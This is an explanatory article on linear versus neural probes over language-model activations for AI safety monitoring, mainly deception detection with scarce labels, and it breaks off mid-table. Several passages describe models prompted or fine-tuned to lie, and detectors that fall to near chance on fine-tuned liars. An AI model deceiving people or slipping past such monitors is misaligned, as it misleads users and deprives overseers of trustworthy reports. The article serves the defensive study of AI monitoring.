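# Linear or neural readouts for AI safety probes, monitors and representation maps when labelled data is scarce

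## What a readout is and what has to be chosen

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, before it produces a word. A readout is a small function trained to convert those numbers into a label such as "deceptive", a score, or another list of numbers. AI safety teams use readouts because the internal numbers may carry information that the model's visible text leaves out, and because a readout takes very little compute to run alongside the model. The main design choice is how flexible the function should be. A linear readout adds up the numbers with fixed weights. A neural readout passes them through a small network and can express many more relations, but it usually needs more labelled examples to learn the right one, and these are often scarce in safety work.

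### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) between them transform each token's vector separately. Each layer takes a linear projection of these vectors as input and adds its output back to them, so at any depth a token's vector is the sum of its embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. An activation is a token's vector at one layer. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

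Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at the last token of a reply can hold a good deal of information about the whole reply. The individual coordinates of that activation need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, and rotate the matrices to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Readouts therefore use directions, which are weighted combinations of all the coordinates.

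### Three jobs for a readout

If a team wants to know which of an assistant model's answers are deceptive, the most direct use of a readout is as an alarm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes at Google DeepMind that screen prompts for attempted cyberattacks. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe is the only extra computation. A deception monitor would work the same way: it would score every answer, and a score above some threshold would trigger a block or a closer review. Its usefulness would depend on how often it is right on live traffic.

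An auditor might instead want evidence that the model represents its own answer as dishonest. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) similarly asked whether one direction in the LLaMA-2 models separates true statements from false ones across different topics. A very flexible readout can be a drawback for the auditor, because the readout itself may work out whether the answer is dishonest, using other information in the activation.

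The third job is translation. A team may have a good deception probe for last year's model and want to use it on the new one, whose coordinates have no fixed relation to the old model's. A representation map is a readout that outputs a vector, such as the matching activation in the other model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) uses a related method. It describes each activation by its angular distances to 600 anchor examples, which gives six different models a common set of coordinates, and then tests probes trained on one model on the others.

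### The main forms

Write x for an activation. A linear readout computes

s = w·x + b

A linear readout multiplies each coordinate of an activation by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. Its boundary between "deceptive" and "honest" is therefore a plane in the space of activations.

There are several ways to get the weights. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and chooses w and b to minimise

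−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where y is 1 for a deceptive answer and 0 for an honest one. The sum grows when the readout gives the correct label a low probability. The last term is L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights. It matters because an activation often has more coordinates than the team has labelled answers, so many different weight vectors fit the labels perfectly, and the penalty favours a small one. Builders normally choose its strength λ by trying several values on held-out examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, fixed it in advance for their main results, since a team with so few positive examples could not spare any for such a test.

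The difference-of-means probe skips the search altogether. Its direction is

w = μ₊ − μ₋

the average activation of the deceptive answers minus the average of the honest ones, with the threshold usually halfway between. Marks and Tegmark argue for it with a hypothetical case that two coordinates are enough to illustrate. Suppose deception shifts the activation along (1, 0), while some unrelated feature, say the formality of the answer, shifts it along (1, 1). If formality varies equally in both classes it averages out, and the difference of means recovers (1, 0). Logistic regression drifts towards (1, −1), which cancels formality completely. That boundary separates this dataset better, but it no longer points the way deception moves the activation. For new data from the same source, Marks and Tegmark apply the same sort of tilt deliberately, multiplying the difference by the inverse of the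 within-class covariance matrix, which gives the classical method called linear discriminant analysis. Someone building an alarm may well want the tilt. An auditor looking for the model's own direction has reason to leave it out.

A two-layer MLP probe computes

s = a·ReLU(Wx + c) + b

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of W is a linear score of its own, and the second layer combines these scores after the cut at zero. This buys the ability to represent combinations. Imagine that one direction carries the answer the model gives (u = +1 for yes, −1 for no) and another carries the answer it has stored as correct (v, coded likewise). The reply is a lie when the two differ. No weighted sum of u and v can flag both kinds of mismatch while passing both kinds of match, but two hidden units can: ReLU(u − v) + ReLU(v − u) equals 2 for every mismatch and 0 for every match.

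An attention probe takes the activations x₁, x₂, … of all the tokens in a reply and computes

s = Σⱼ αⱼ (v·xⱼ) + b, with αⱼ = exp(q·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·xₖ)

Here v is a trained vector that scores each token, and q is a trained vector that sets each token's weight. For activations with 4,000 coordinates, a linear readout has 4,001 numbers to fit and this attention probe has 8,001. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares linear probes with an MLP probe that has 128 hidden units, which would have about 512,000 numbers to fit at this activation size. These counts are only a rough guide to capacity, the range of functions a readout can fit, because regularisation narrows that range.

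### Why a linear readout might be enough

In the mismatch example, a linear readout suffices if the model's own layers have already computed the mismatch and added it to the residual stream along a separate direction. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent features as directions in this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis (all features) from a weak one (some features), and argues that any such claim must specify the model, layer, feature definition and dataset. The survey also describes a small model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%. Colour is ownership combined with whose turn it is, so the colour probes faced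 the same kind of mismatch as in the lie example.

The weak form is well supported, but it doesn't settle whether deception is one of the features it covers. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes to separate deceptive from non-deceptive arguments. Accuracy was at chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70–80% on models above 7 billion, and over 90% on the versions trained for reasoning. The paper also removed each direction it found and searched again. In some models, nearly 100 directions separated the two kinds of argument, so it is risky to speak of "the" deception direction.

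Even a feature that lies along a direction can be hard to read linearly, because other active features interfere. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show that if at most k of m possible features are active at once, a suitable nonlinear decoder can recover them all from about k log(m/k) coordinates, while a linear decoder needs a number that grows roughly with k². So for some numbers of coordinates, the features are stored linearly but only a nonlinear readout can recover all of them.

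The best-known exception to "one feature, one direction" is the days of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the seven days in order around a circle, within a plane of the activation space. Within that plane, a straight line can still separate Tuesday from the other six days, or the weekend from the working week, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. Chris Olah makes the general point in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that a property fixed in advance, as it is in probing, still corresponds to a direction. The gaps between the days do not necessarily mean anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that clock times shift a day's position by at most about 6 degrees, against 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and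 that phrases like "very rainy" shift it about as much, so a map that decoded the angle as a time of day would capture very little information.

### Capacity and input span

A readout also has an input span, which is the set of tokens and layers it reads. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses the notation g(φ(X)), where X holds the activations of all the tokens, φ pools them into one vector, and g turns that vector into a score. One can make g more flexible without changing X, or add more tokens to X and keep g linear. The span can also grow across layers, as in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), where the lie detectors average activations over the reply and take in one further depth at each step.

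Common pooling rules keep only the last token, average over tokens, take the maximum, or learn the weights, as an attention probe does. For a linear readout, averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation, but for an MLP it does not. "Max pooling" is ambiguous even for linear probes. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, take the highest per-token score, while Tyagi and Heimersheim apply the maximum to the activations before scoring.

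Pooling alone can change results substantially. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) varies only the pooling rule for a difference-of-means probe. The probe's average AUROC (a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was 0.952 with the last token, 0.932 with the mean over the response, 0.885 with the maximum and 0.853 with the mean over all tokens. But the last token did consistently badly when McKenzie and colleagues tried to detect high-stakes conversations, a task that often depends on the whole text. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), averaging lowered the AUROC for truthfulness and made no significant difference for sentiment, which is spread across a review.

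This makes many published comparisons hard to interpret. The Gemini attention probe of Kramár and colleagues passes every activation through an MLP before pooling, whereas the attention probe McKenzie and colleagues use has only the two vectors q and v. If the Gemini probe beats a mean-pooled linear probe, the gain could come from the MLP or from the learned pooling. Separating the two effects requires a further run that changes only one of these components.

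### Scores, thresholds and shifted data

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. It needs no threshold, which makes it useful for comparing readouts but rather misleading for judging monitors. A monitor needs a threshold, and should be judged by the share of deceptive answers it catches at that threshold and the share of honest answers it flags (the false-positive rate). McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, at a 1% false-positive rate, it caught about 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language-model classifier caught about 55%.

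Suppose a deception monitor had the same rates, and one answer in 10,000 were deceptive. In a million answers, it would catch 43 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. That many false alarms may be tolerable if each one only sends the answer to a second check that takes more resources, but would not be if each one blocked a user.

Thresholds are also easy to get wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a linear deception probe caught at least 96% of cases at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026), found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and got 73.2% after correcting it.

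All these figures hold for data like the test set. A readout that does well on that data can still fail under distribution shift, when the data it is used on differs from the data it was trained on. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Cooney and colleagues tested deception detectors on models prompted to lie and on models fine-tuned to lie. For detectors based on activations or output probabilities, median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was 0.81–0.85 for the prompted models but 0.50–0.65 for the fine-tuned ones, where 0.5 is guessing.

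### Why labels are scarce

Some labels are easy to produce. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write and grade their training examples, then checked samples of its labels on the evaluation data by hand. This is reasonable when the stakes of a conversation are visible in its text. Cyber misuse is harder to label because harmful requests closely resemble legitimate defensive ones, and a labeller needs enough security knowledge to tell them apart. Deception is harder still because an honest mistake and a lie can consist of the same words, and the label depends on what the model had stored as true and on the purpose of the answer.

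Clear cases of models deceiving people for their own ends are rare, so researchers mostly elicit deception. Typically, as in the Liars' Bench dataset, they instruct a model to deceive and count a wrong answer as a lie if the model otherwise answers that question correctly. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that such methods produce real examples of deception. When prompted to play a secret agent with a breach to hide, Gemini 2.5 Pro included stage directions about its posture in its reply, which suggests it was writing fiction more than trying to deceive anyone. When told that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini maintained this so firmly that the prompt may have changed what it believed, in which case its answer was not a lie.

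A model fine-tuned to lie may not believe anything different from what it says. Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of such models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. Their own replacement models state the hidden belief in their written reasoning, which makes the labels more reliable but limits them to lies that are readable in that reasoning.

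A builder can collect any number of ordinary answers, but may have perhaps one to three verified cases of the behaviour the readout is supposed to catch. Tyagi and Heimersheim describe this imbalance as "few vs. thousands".

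## How the number of labels limits what a readout can learn

Suppose a team labels 200 answers as deceptive or honest and fits a probe to them. If it had happened to label a different 200 answers from the same source, it would have ended up with a somewhat different probe. The bias-variance decomposition uses this comparison to split up a readout's expected error. Write f(x) for the true score of an activation x, f̂(x) for the score from a probe fitted to a random training sample, and y for a new label, which equals f(x) plus noise of variance σ². Averaged over training samples and noise,

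E[(y − f̂(x))²] = (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + Var[f̂(x)] + σ²

The first term is the squared bias (in the statistical sense), the error that would remain if the team averaged the probes from all possible samples. The second is the variance, how much the score varies from one sample to the next. The last is noise in the labels, which no readout can remove. The sum is exact only for squared error, but bias and variance also lower accuracy and AUROC.

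In the earlier mismatch example, a reply is a lie if the model's answer differs from the one it has stored as correct. A linear readout has a large bias on this task, and more labels do not reduce it. An MLP can represent the mismatch, but it can also represent many chance patterns in the training sample. The textbook expectation is that bias falls and variance rises as a readout gains parameters. For an activation with 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe has 4,097 parameters and an MLP probe with 256 hidden units has 1,049,089. With 200 labels, even the linear probe has about 20 parameters per label, so it is a less cautious choice than the comparison with the MLP suggests.

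### A linear probe can memorise its labels

In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many ways of labelling a set of points a flat boundary can reproduce. For p points with N coordinates, there are 2^p ways to assign two labels. The number that a plane through the origin can separate perfectly is

C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

provided the points are in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Each labelling that was separable before remains separable with at least one label for the new point. If some separating plane passes exactly through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so that labelling turns into two. Forcing the plane through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are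 C(p, N−1) such cases, and C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1).

When p is no larger than N, the sum includes all the binomial coefficients, so C(p, N) equals 2^p and every labelling is separable. A team with 300 activations of 4,096 coordinates could shuffle the labels at random and still find a linear probe that fits them perfectly. With 8,192 activations, half of all possible labellings would still be separable. If the team first reduced each of the 300 activations to 50 coordinates, fewer than one in 10³⁰ labellings would be separable.

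Probes do memorise labels on real activations, even though these may not be in general position. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, trained logistic-regression probes to tell which of two social groups a sentence mentions. In one set of experiments, 70% of the sentences mentioned neither group and had random labels. The probes still reached an AUROC of about 1 on their training data. With 300 examples in all, they reached 0.67 to 0.73 on held-out sentences. A perfect fit to a few hundred training labels is therefore no evidence that a probe has found a real pattern.

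### Why the parameter count does not settle the variance

When many weight vectors fit the labels perfectly, the variance depends on which one training produces. Even without an L2 penalty, the training algorithm may tend towards small weights, which is known as implicit regularisation. For example, gradient descent on squared error, started from zero weights, converges to the smallest weight vector that fits every label.

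One can also bound the error using the size of the weights and ignore their number. Suppose all activations lie within a distance ρ of some centre, and consider only linear probes whose weight vector has length at most Λ. Hai and Li show that with probability at least 1 − δ, all such probes satisfy

error ≤ training loss + 2Λρ/√n + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n))

where n is the number of labels and the training loss also penalises examples that fall close to the boundary. The number of coordinates does not appear. A probe on 4,096 coordinates with small weights can have a better guarantee than one on 50 coordinates with large weights.

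The bound gives only a weak practical guarantee. Training loss can reach zero only if Λρ is at least 1, so with 300 labels and 95% confidence the bound cannot guarantee an error rate below about 35%. It is useful for showing what to control, including the size of the probe's weights. In Hai and Li's experiments with a weak penalty, the gap between training and test AUROC shrank very slowly as they added labels, roughly as n^(−0.09), because the fitted probes used larger weights when labels were few. With a penalty 100 times as strong, the gap shrank roughly as n^(−0.3) to n^(−0.4), much closer to the n^(−0.5) in the bound.

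The textbook expectation that larger models have lower bias but higher variance can fail for neural networks. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) reports that measured bias and variance both fell as fully connected networks became wider, on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) and other data. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) divides the variance into a part due to the training sample, which stopped depending on width once the networks were large enough, and a part due to the randomness of optimisation, which kept falling. The same paper notes that the tradeoff does hold for many other methods, such as nearest neighbours and kernel regression. So an MLP probe with 256 hidden units need not have more variance than one with 64. But these experiments only compare neural networks of different widths, so they give no reason to expect a neural probe to have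 less variance than a well-regularised linear one.

Even for linear readouts, variance does not simply rise with the number of inputs. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, analyse a two-step procedure that suits safety teams well, since they have few labels but any number of unlabelled activations. The first step runs principal component analysis (PCA) on unlabelled data, which finds the directions along which the data vary most, and keeps the top m. The second step fits a linear regression on those m components with n labels, taking the smallest weights when several solutions fit. In the limit of large m and n, the label noise enters the error multiplied by

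min(m/n, 1) / |m/n − 1|

With 200 labels, this factor is 0.33 for 50 components, 9 for 180, and 10 for 220, and it has no finite limit at exactly 200. For 4,096 components, it is only 0.05. The variance peaks when there are as many components as labels and then falls again, a pattern called double descent, so without a penalty the worst choice is to keep about as many components as there are labels. At 4,096 components the variance is low, but 200 labels determine the weights in only 200 of the 4,096 directions. The fit therefore recovers about 5% of the squared length of a typical true weight vector, and nearly all the remaining error is bias. Fifty components would be far better here if they contain the signal.

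### A worked example with two Gaussian classes

A case simple enough to solve by hand shows how much the number of coordinates can matter. Suppose honest and deceptive activations each follow a Gaussian distribution with identity covariance, so the coordinates are independent and each has variance 1. The two means differ by a vector δ of length s. The team has n labels, half in each class, and fits a difference-of-means probe.

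Each class mean comes from n/2 examples, so each of its coordinates has an error with variance 2/n. The difference of the two means is then w = δ + e, where every coordinate of e has variance 4/n. For any fixed w, the score of a random deceptive answer minus that of a random honest one is Gaussian with mean w·δ and variance 2‖w‖², which gives

AUROC = Φ(w·δ / (√2 ‖w‖))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. On average w·δ equals s², and ‖w‖² equals s² plus the accumulated error 4d/n, where d is the number of coordinates. Putting in these averages gives

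AUROC ≈ Φ(s² / √(2(s² + 4d/n)))

Watanabe, Hyodo and colleagues (2014) prove the corresponding result for the error rate in *Asymptotic Properties of the Misclassification Errors for Euclidean Distance Discriminant Rule*. In this example, the error rate approaches Φ(−s² / (2√(s² + 4d/n))) as d and n grow together.

If s = 2, the AUROC would be 0.92 with unlimited labels. With 200 labels and 4,096 coordinates, the squared length of the signal is 4 and that of the noise is about 82, so the AUROC falls to 0.62.

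| Coordinates | AUROC with 200 labels | AUROC with 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 512 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 4,096 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

Cutting the coordinates from 4,096 to 50 improves this probe more than collecting ten times as many labels would, provided those 50 contain the whole signal. Without this cut, the team would need about 16,000 labels to match the 0.90. Replacing the linear probe with an MLP would not raise the ceiling of 0.92, because no readout can do better than that on these classes. In a case like this, the number of coordinates matters much more than whether the probe is linear or neural.

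*High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* (Fan and Fan, 2008) proves a more general version for tumour classification, where researchers have thousands of gene measurements and tens of patients. A classifier built from the class means can do no better than guessing, even if the classes are perfectly separable, because the small errors in thousands of estimated means add up. Fan and Fan propose keeping only the features that differ most clearly between the classes according to a t-test. For activations, PCA seems the more natural way to reduce dimensions, because a signal may be spread thinly over all the coordinates and because PCA uses no labels.

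The same noise makes two classes look further apart than they are. The squared distance between the two estimated means averages s² + 4d/n, so with 768 coordinates and 300 labels, two identical classes would appear √(4 × 768/300) = 3.2 standard deviations apart. Hai and Li found 3.24 in a simulation of this size with a true separation of zero. They got 0.50 when they estimated the difference separately on each half of the data and combined the two estimates, so that the errors tended to cancel. A team estimating its own s for the formula should do something similar.

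For the same total number of labels, an unbalanced set gives a worse readout. With n₊ deceptive and n₋ honest examples, the 4/n in the formula becomes 1/n₊ + 1/n₋. With three deceptive examples and 3,000 honest ones, the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.53 for 4,096 coordinates and 0.73 for 50. Adding more honest examples hardly helps, because almost all the noise comes from the mean of the three deceptive ones.

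The usual threshold, halfway between the two class means, also fails. With 4,096 coordinates, the mean of three deceptive examples is at a squared distance of about 1,365 from the true deceptive mean, while the mean of 3,000 honest examples is very close to the true honest mean. This shifts the scores towards honest, so nearly every new answer, deceptive or not, is closer to the honest mean and goes unflagged. Watanabe and colleagues subtract an estimate of this shift. A team could also set the threshold on held-out honest answers, since it has plenty of those. The shift doesn't change the AUROC, so someone who looked only at the AUROC would miss the problem.

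### How many dimensions real activations have

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the example is usually too pessimistic. For a general covariance matrix Σ, the term 4d/n in Watanabe and colleagues' result becomes 4 tr(Σ²)/n, where tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squared variances along the principal directions. Suppose 50 directions have variance 1 and the other 4,046 have variance 0.01. The sum is 50.4, and a signal of length 2 within the first 50 directions gives an AUROC of 0.90 with 200 labels, even if the probe reads all 4,096 coordinates. Removing the low-variance directions would barely change this result because they contribute almost no noise.

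Language-model activations seem to behave like this in the cases researchers have checked. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), difference-of-means probes for detecting rhetorical questions had a negligible difference in AUROC between the first 64 principal components and the full space. The 64th component explained well below 1% of the variance. Using only 64 components did make logistic-regression probes train more stably. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), linear probes on 100 components scored within 0.006 of probes on the full activations. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the best accuracy for each target stayed within 5 percentage points as the number of components varied from 4 to 64.

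So PCA may not bring an improvement as large as the jump from 0.62 to 0.90, but it seems to do little harm, and it makes a neural readout much smaller. An MLP with 256 hidden units has 13,313 parameters on 50 components, compared with more than a million without PCA. But PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, and the signal may not be among them. Njaradi and colleagues find that keeping very few components is best when unlabelled data are plentiful and labels scarce, but the benefit depends on how well the high-variance directions line up with the task. Deception might well have a small effect compared with differences in topic and style. A sensible check is to fit the probe with several numbers of components and see whether held-out performance drops for the smallest ones.

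High-variance directions can also make a probe worse. If topic varies a lot but is unrelated to the label, its squared variance can make up most of tr(Σ²), and a chance difference in topic between the two classes can dominate the difference of means. PCA does not help, because it keeps high-variance directions. Linear discriminant analysis tilts the probe away from them, which can help if the team can estimate the covariance well enough.

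### Choosing between two linear probes

The difference-of-means probe is a generative classifier, which means it models how activations vary within each class and derives the boundary from that. Logistic regression is discriminative, meaning that it fits the boundary directly. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compares logistic regression with naive Bayes, a generative classifier that treats the features as independent within each class. With unlimited data, logistic regression has the lower error because it doesn't assume independence. But naive Bayes approaches its own, higher error limit with far fewer labels. In the paper's analysis, the number of labels required grows with the logarithm of the number of features for naive Bayes, and in proportion to the number of features for logistic regression. Naive Bayes can therefore be more accurate when labels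 are scarce.

The number of labels a generative probe needs grows with the logarithm of d in Ng and Jordan's favourable case, but in proportion to d in the Gaussian example, where the noise depends on d/n. The results differ because a good share of the features are informative in Ng and Jordan's case, so each added feature brings signal as well as noise. In the Gaussian example, the signal s stays at 2 however many coordinates the probe reads. Adding more layers to a probe's input could resemble either case, depending on how much signal the new features add.

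Xue and Titterington ran further experiments and simulations in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”* and doubted that the two regimes appear reliably. In *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) examined the same question for classifiers on the frozen features of large pretrained models, where they observed that people mostly use logistic regression by default.

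The choice between logistic regression and the difference of means is a matter of degree, because the L2 penalty connects them. As the penalty λ grows, the logistic regression weights shrink towards zero and their direction approaches μ₊ − μ₋, the difference of means. A team with very few labels can start with the difference of means or a large λ, then lower λ once it has enough labels to test whether this helps.

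### When no readout can beat a linear one

In the Gaussian example, a linear readout is Bayes-optimal, which means that no other function of the activation separates the classes better. To see why, take the logarithm of the ratio of the two class densities at x. If the classes share a covariance matrix Σ, the quadratic terms cancel and the log ratio is

δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)

where m is the midpoint between the two class means. This is a weighted sum of coordinates plus a constant, and the best possible detector only has to compare it with a threshold. Hai and Li give the resulting AUROC as Φ(s/√2), with s now measured in units that take the covariance into account. An MLP can at best learn to compute the same score.

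When the covariances are unequal, the quadratic terms remain and the best boundary is curved. In the extreme case, deceptive activations have the same mean as honest ones but a larger spread. No linear readout then does better than chance, but an activation's distance from the mean is a useful score.

The mismatch example fails in another way. It has the structure of the logical function XOR, with lies clustered around (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and honest replies around (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The two class means coincide, so the difference of means is zero. For any weights w, the scores of both classes are symmetric around the same value, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Cover's formula also applies here. Adding a constant gives each of four points in a plane three coordinates, so C(4, 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings are separable. When the points are the corners of a square, the two inseparable labellings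 are the XOR labellings.

Memorising the training set can hide this failure. If the four clusters sit inside a space of 4,096 noisy coordinates, a linear probe fitted to 300 examples will use the noise to separate the training set perfectly, then perform at chance on new answers. A probe that had too few labels would look the same. Adding labels helps distinguish the two explanations, because variance shrinks as labels accumulate and this bias does not.

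### When most examples carry no signal

Besides having few labels, a team may have many that tell it nothing. Hai and Li model this with a purity α, the share of examples that carry any evidence of their label. In their setting, a marked sentence is one like "The woman works as a doctor", an unmarked sentence has "person" instead, and the probe predicts the group. If unmarked sentences lie halfway between the two groups, the best possible AUROC is

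α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

The three terms correspond to the three kinds of pair that AUROC compares. With probability α², both examples are marked and the full separation applies. If only one is marked, half the separation remains, and if neither is, the ranking is random. At α = 0.3, even perfect separation of the marked sentences gives an AUROC of only 0.755. Under these assumptions, the limit applies to every readout, including neural ones, because the activations don't contain the missing information.

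Hai and Li tested the formula on six models from 110 million to 7 billion parameters, with markers for gender, race, religion and age. They measured s on fully marked data, where every probe had an AUROC of 1.000, and used s to predict the AUROC at nine levels of purity. The median error across the 24 combinations was 0.015. A deception dataset in which many "lies" leave no trace in the activations might have a similar ceiling, and a team could easily mistake that ceiling for a weakness of the linear probe.

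At low purity, a test may be unable to find a signal that exists. The smallest detectable purity is approximately

α* ≈ 2.05 (z₁ + z₂) / (s √n)

where n is now the number of held-out examples, z₁ is set by the accepted rate of false detections and z₂ by the desired chance of a true one. For s = 2, 300 held-out examples, a 5% rate of false detections and an 80% chance of finding a real signal, this gives 2.05 × (1.645 + 0.842)/(2 × 17.3) ≈ 0.15. If fewer than about 15% of the examples carry the signal, a result at chance tells an auditor very little. That figure assumes the best possible probe. In Hai and Li's simulations, fitted probes needed a purity roughly 2 to 2.5 times as high as the theoretical threshold.

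They also tested whether nonlinear readouts do better than linear ones on real activations. They compared a linear probe with a kernel support vector machine (SVM), which can draw curved boundaries, and an MLP with 64 hidden units. Each was tested with 300 examples in each of 72 settings, covering every combination of the six models, four types of marker, and purities of 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The linear probe found a statistically significant signal in 69 settings, the MLP in 53 and the SVM in 46. The median difference in AUROC from the linear probe was −0.015 for the MLP and −0.068 for the SVM. The MLP beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 in only four settings, and the SVM in none.

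The gap of 16 detections between the linear probe and the MLP overstates the difference in their performance. At a purity of 0.1, the highest AUROC possible under the formula is 0.595, and a detection needs about 0.577 to be significant, so a loss of 0.02 is enough to turn a detection into a miss. The task also suits linear probes, which separate the fully marked sentences perfectly and leave almost no bias for a neural readout to remove. The experiment therefore mainly measures how much extra capacity reduces performance when it brings no benefit. Hai and Li used fixed settings for all three methods, and a network with better tuning or a stronger prior might lose less. Benchmarks on small tabular datasets test this possibility more directly.

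Three of the MLP's four gains were on BERT-base, the model on which linear probes fell furthest below the maximum AUROC given by the purity formula. Hai and Li suggest using this shortfall as a signal to try a nonlinear probe. This rule is reasonable when a team can measure s and α, but a shortfall can also come from training the linear probe on too few labels. The team should therefore check first whether a stronger penalty or fewer components closes the gap.

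## What benchmarks on small tables show

A set of 300 labelled activations is a small table, with one row per answer, one column per coordinate and a final column for the label. Researchers have compared linear and flexible methods far more often on small tables of medical, financial and industrial data than on activations. Some of these comparisons include neural methods with better tuning or stronger priors than the MLP in Hai and Li's experiment, so they can show whether that MLP did worse because it was neural or because its prior was too weak.

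### Logistic regression on 44 small tables

*Squeezing Lemons with Hammers* (Knauer and Rodner, 2024) compared L2-regularised logistic regression with four more complex methods on 44 binary classification tables of 32 to 500 rows (median 204). Two of these methods, AutoPrognosis and AutoGluon, are AutoML systems, which try many kinds of model, tune them and combine the best ones. The other two, TabPFN and HyperFast, are neural networks pretrained on other tables. Logistic regression had only its penalty λ to tune, with four values to choose from.

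Logistic regression matched or beat the best of the four complex methods on test AUROC for 16% of the tables. It came within 1% of the best on 34% of the tables, within 2% on 48% and within 3% on 55%. Knauer and Rodner therefore recommend starting with logistic regression and moving to something more complex only if the result isn't good enough. They also cite a systematic review of clinical prediction models by Christodoulou and colleagues (2019), which found no average difference in discrimination between logistic regression and more complex machine learning.

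The comparison puts logistic regression at a disadvantage, because nobody could have known in advance which of its four rivals would do best on each table. But the 3% margin is generous. If the best method has an AUROC of 0.95, logistic regression is within the margin at about 0.92, where it puts 8% of positive-negative pairs in the wrong order instead of 5%. On the other 45% of the tables, it was more than 3% behind.

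Across all 44 tables, AutoPrognosis and TabPFN ranked significantly higher than logistic regression, while AutoGluon and HyperFast did not. TabPFN's result is probably too favourable, since its developers had used 45% of these tables when they designed its prior. AutoPrognosis's result does not have this problem, so it is stronger evidence against always preferring a linear model. *PMLBmini* (Knauer, Grimm and Rodner, 2024) turned the 44 tables into a public benchmark with an option to exclude those used in designing TabPFN's prior.

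The study also doesn't support a rule such as "use a linear model below 200 rows". The number of rows barely correlated with a complex method's advantage over logistic regression (between −0.09 and 0.08). The advantage tended to be larger where there were fewer labels in the smaller class relative to the number of columns (correlations between −0.20 and −0.36), which is the opposite of what the usual argument about overfitting predicts. With only 44 tables, correlations of up to about 0.3 can easily arise by chance, so this evidence is weak, but it doesn't favour the linear model.

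Tuning was a problem for the complex methods. AutoPrognosis has logistic regression among its candidates, yet on some tables it did worse than logistic regression alone. Choosing between models also requires labels, and small samples make the choice unreliable. On a test fold with 50 positive and 50 negative examples, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.04, which is larger than many of the differences a team would want to detect. If a team tries twenty probe designs on such a fold and picks the best, its choice will mostly reflect chance.

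### Pretrained models on newer benchmarks

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, launched a public leaderboard based on 51 tables, which they selected by hand from 1,053. Each has at least 500 training rows. Methods get an Elo rating, as in chess, from how often they beat one another. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) with default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, list all 99 entries as of October 2026. Some of them are:

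| Method | All 51 tables | 38 classification tables | 13 regression tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |
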